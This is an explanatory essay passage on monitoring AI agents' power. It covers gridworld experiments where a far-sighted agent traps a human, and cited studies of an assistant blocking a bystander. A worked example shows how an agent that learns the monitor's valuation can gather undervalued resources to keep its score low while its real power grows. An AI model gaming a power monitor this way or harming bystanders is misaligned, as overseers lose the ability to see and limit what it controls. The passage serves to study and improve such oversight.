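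In one experiment, researchers put a human and an AI with unrelated goals in a maze with 31 cells. They calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions and measured the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means positions that are good for the AI tend to be bad for the human.

| | Can share a cell | Can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
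| Far-sighted ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the human and the AI could block each other, the far-sighted AI had the most POWER when it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Its POWER was high before it blocked anyone, so a monitor using this measure would flag the AI for approaching the corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9. Blocking had the opposite effect on the correlation for short-sighted agents, because both had less POWER when they were next to each other and so shared an interest in keeping apart.

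The corridor result is good evidence that this kind of POWER can reflect an agent's ability to restrict someone else. The correlations are harder to apply to an office. Each goal gave a random value to every combination of the two positions, so the human's reward depended on where the AI stood even when neither could get in the other's way. Most office goals don't depend on another agent's position like this. An agent that wants to recover a file usually doesn't care what its rival is doing, so the conflict between their powers would probably be weaker.

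Sometimes an agent restricts one person in a way that doesn't benefit the person it is helping. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) describe a simulated assistant that pushed a box to free its user and blocked a bystander's way out of a hallway. The two people weren't competing, since both could stand on the goal square at once. The assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside instead of pushing the box.

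Another assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and did so more often as training went on. The effect requires a narrow passage, and Yang and colleagues chose layouts that had one, so the results don't show how common it would be elsewhere. But they show that a measure of one party's power can leave an agent indifferent between a harmless act and a harmful one. A monitor could catch the difference by scoring the power of the people around the agent as well as the agent's own.

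### When the agent adapts to the measure

So far, the agent has chosen its actions without considering the monitor. An agent that learns which actions get flagged may switch to resources that the measure undervalues.

Suppose the agent's job requires both money and contacts, and any combination will do as long as the budget in thousands of dollars, multiplied by the number of contacts, comes to 20. The agent picks the combination with the lowest measured power. If the measure values a contact at $p$ thousand dollars, the agent minimises $b + pg$ subject to $bg = 20$, which gives

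$$g = \sqrt{20/p}, \qquad b = \sqrt{20p}.$$

Suppose a contact is really worth \$5,000 to the company's managers, but the measure may value it at less:

| Value of a contact in the measure | Budget | Contacts | Measured power | Power at \$5,000 a contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$5,000 | \$10,000 | 2 | \$20,000 | \$20,000 |
| \$1,250 | \$5,000 | 4 | \$10,000 | \$25,000 |
| \$200 | \$2,000 | 10 | \$4,000 | \$52,000 |

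As the measure's value for a contact falls, the agent's score falls too, while its power by the managers' own standard more than doubles. A monitor that flagged any score above \$15,000 would flag the agent only when it had the least power by that standard. If the measure left out contacts, the agent could bring its score as close to zero as it liked by collecting more of them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and who gives an agent an objective that mentions only some of them. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise the agent could reduce an unmentioned attribute further to get more of something its objective counts.

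Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best mix has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, total value rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever pair of attributes the objective included.

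An agent that wants to keep its measured power low has the opposite incentive, so the unlisted resource grows instead of shrinking. Listing every resource doesn't fully solve the problem either, as the row with contacts at \$200 shows. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to agents whose objective includes everything people value, and finds conditions under which optimising that objective can still be catastrophic.

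Evidence from AI agents is mixed. Mujtaba and colleagues steered their point-scoring agents in text games away from one kind of behaviour at a time, using a separate model to predict which actions involved it. Killing and power-seeking tended to rise when deception and spying fell, and vice versa. They think this is probably because the games often let an agent commit a milder wrong instead of a worse one, such as lying to someone rather than killing them.

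The different kinds of power don't seem to have replaced each other, however. Without steering, the agent's total power score was 163.67, where 100 is the score of an agent that acts at random. Four steered agents each avoided one kind of power, with the predictions and the agent's training weighted equally in its choices. Their totals averaged 96.4, with a standard deviation of 2.3. If an agent that avoided money had simply sought social influence instead, its total should have stayed much higher.

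This is weaker evidence against substitution than it looks, because the researchers steered the agents after training, so the agents had no chance to learn which other kinds of power would earn back the points they had lost. An agent trained against a power penalty for millions of steps would have that chance, and the office calculation suggests what it might learn.

*A Fair Objective* recommends that an AI system only softly maximise its measure of human power, choosing better-scoring actions more often but not always, because any such measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. It can also help to revise the measure as the agent's behaviour changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better in their model by updating the objective over time. A company that saw its agent's contacts climb from two to four could raise the value its measure assigns to contacts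 before the agent reached ten. To notice the climb, it would have to count contacts separately, even while the measure assigned them almost no value.
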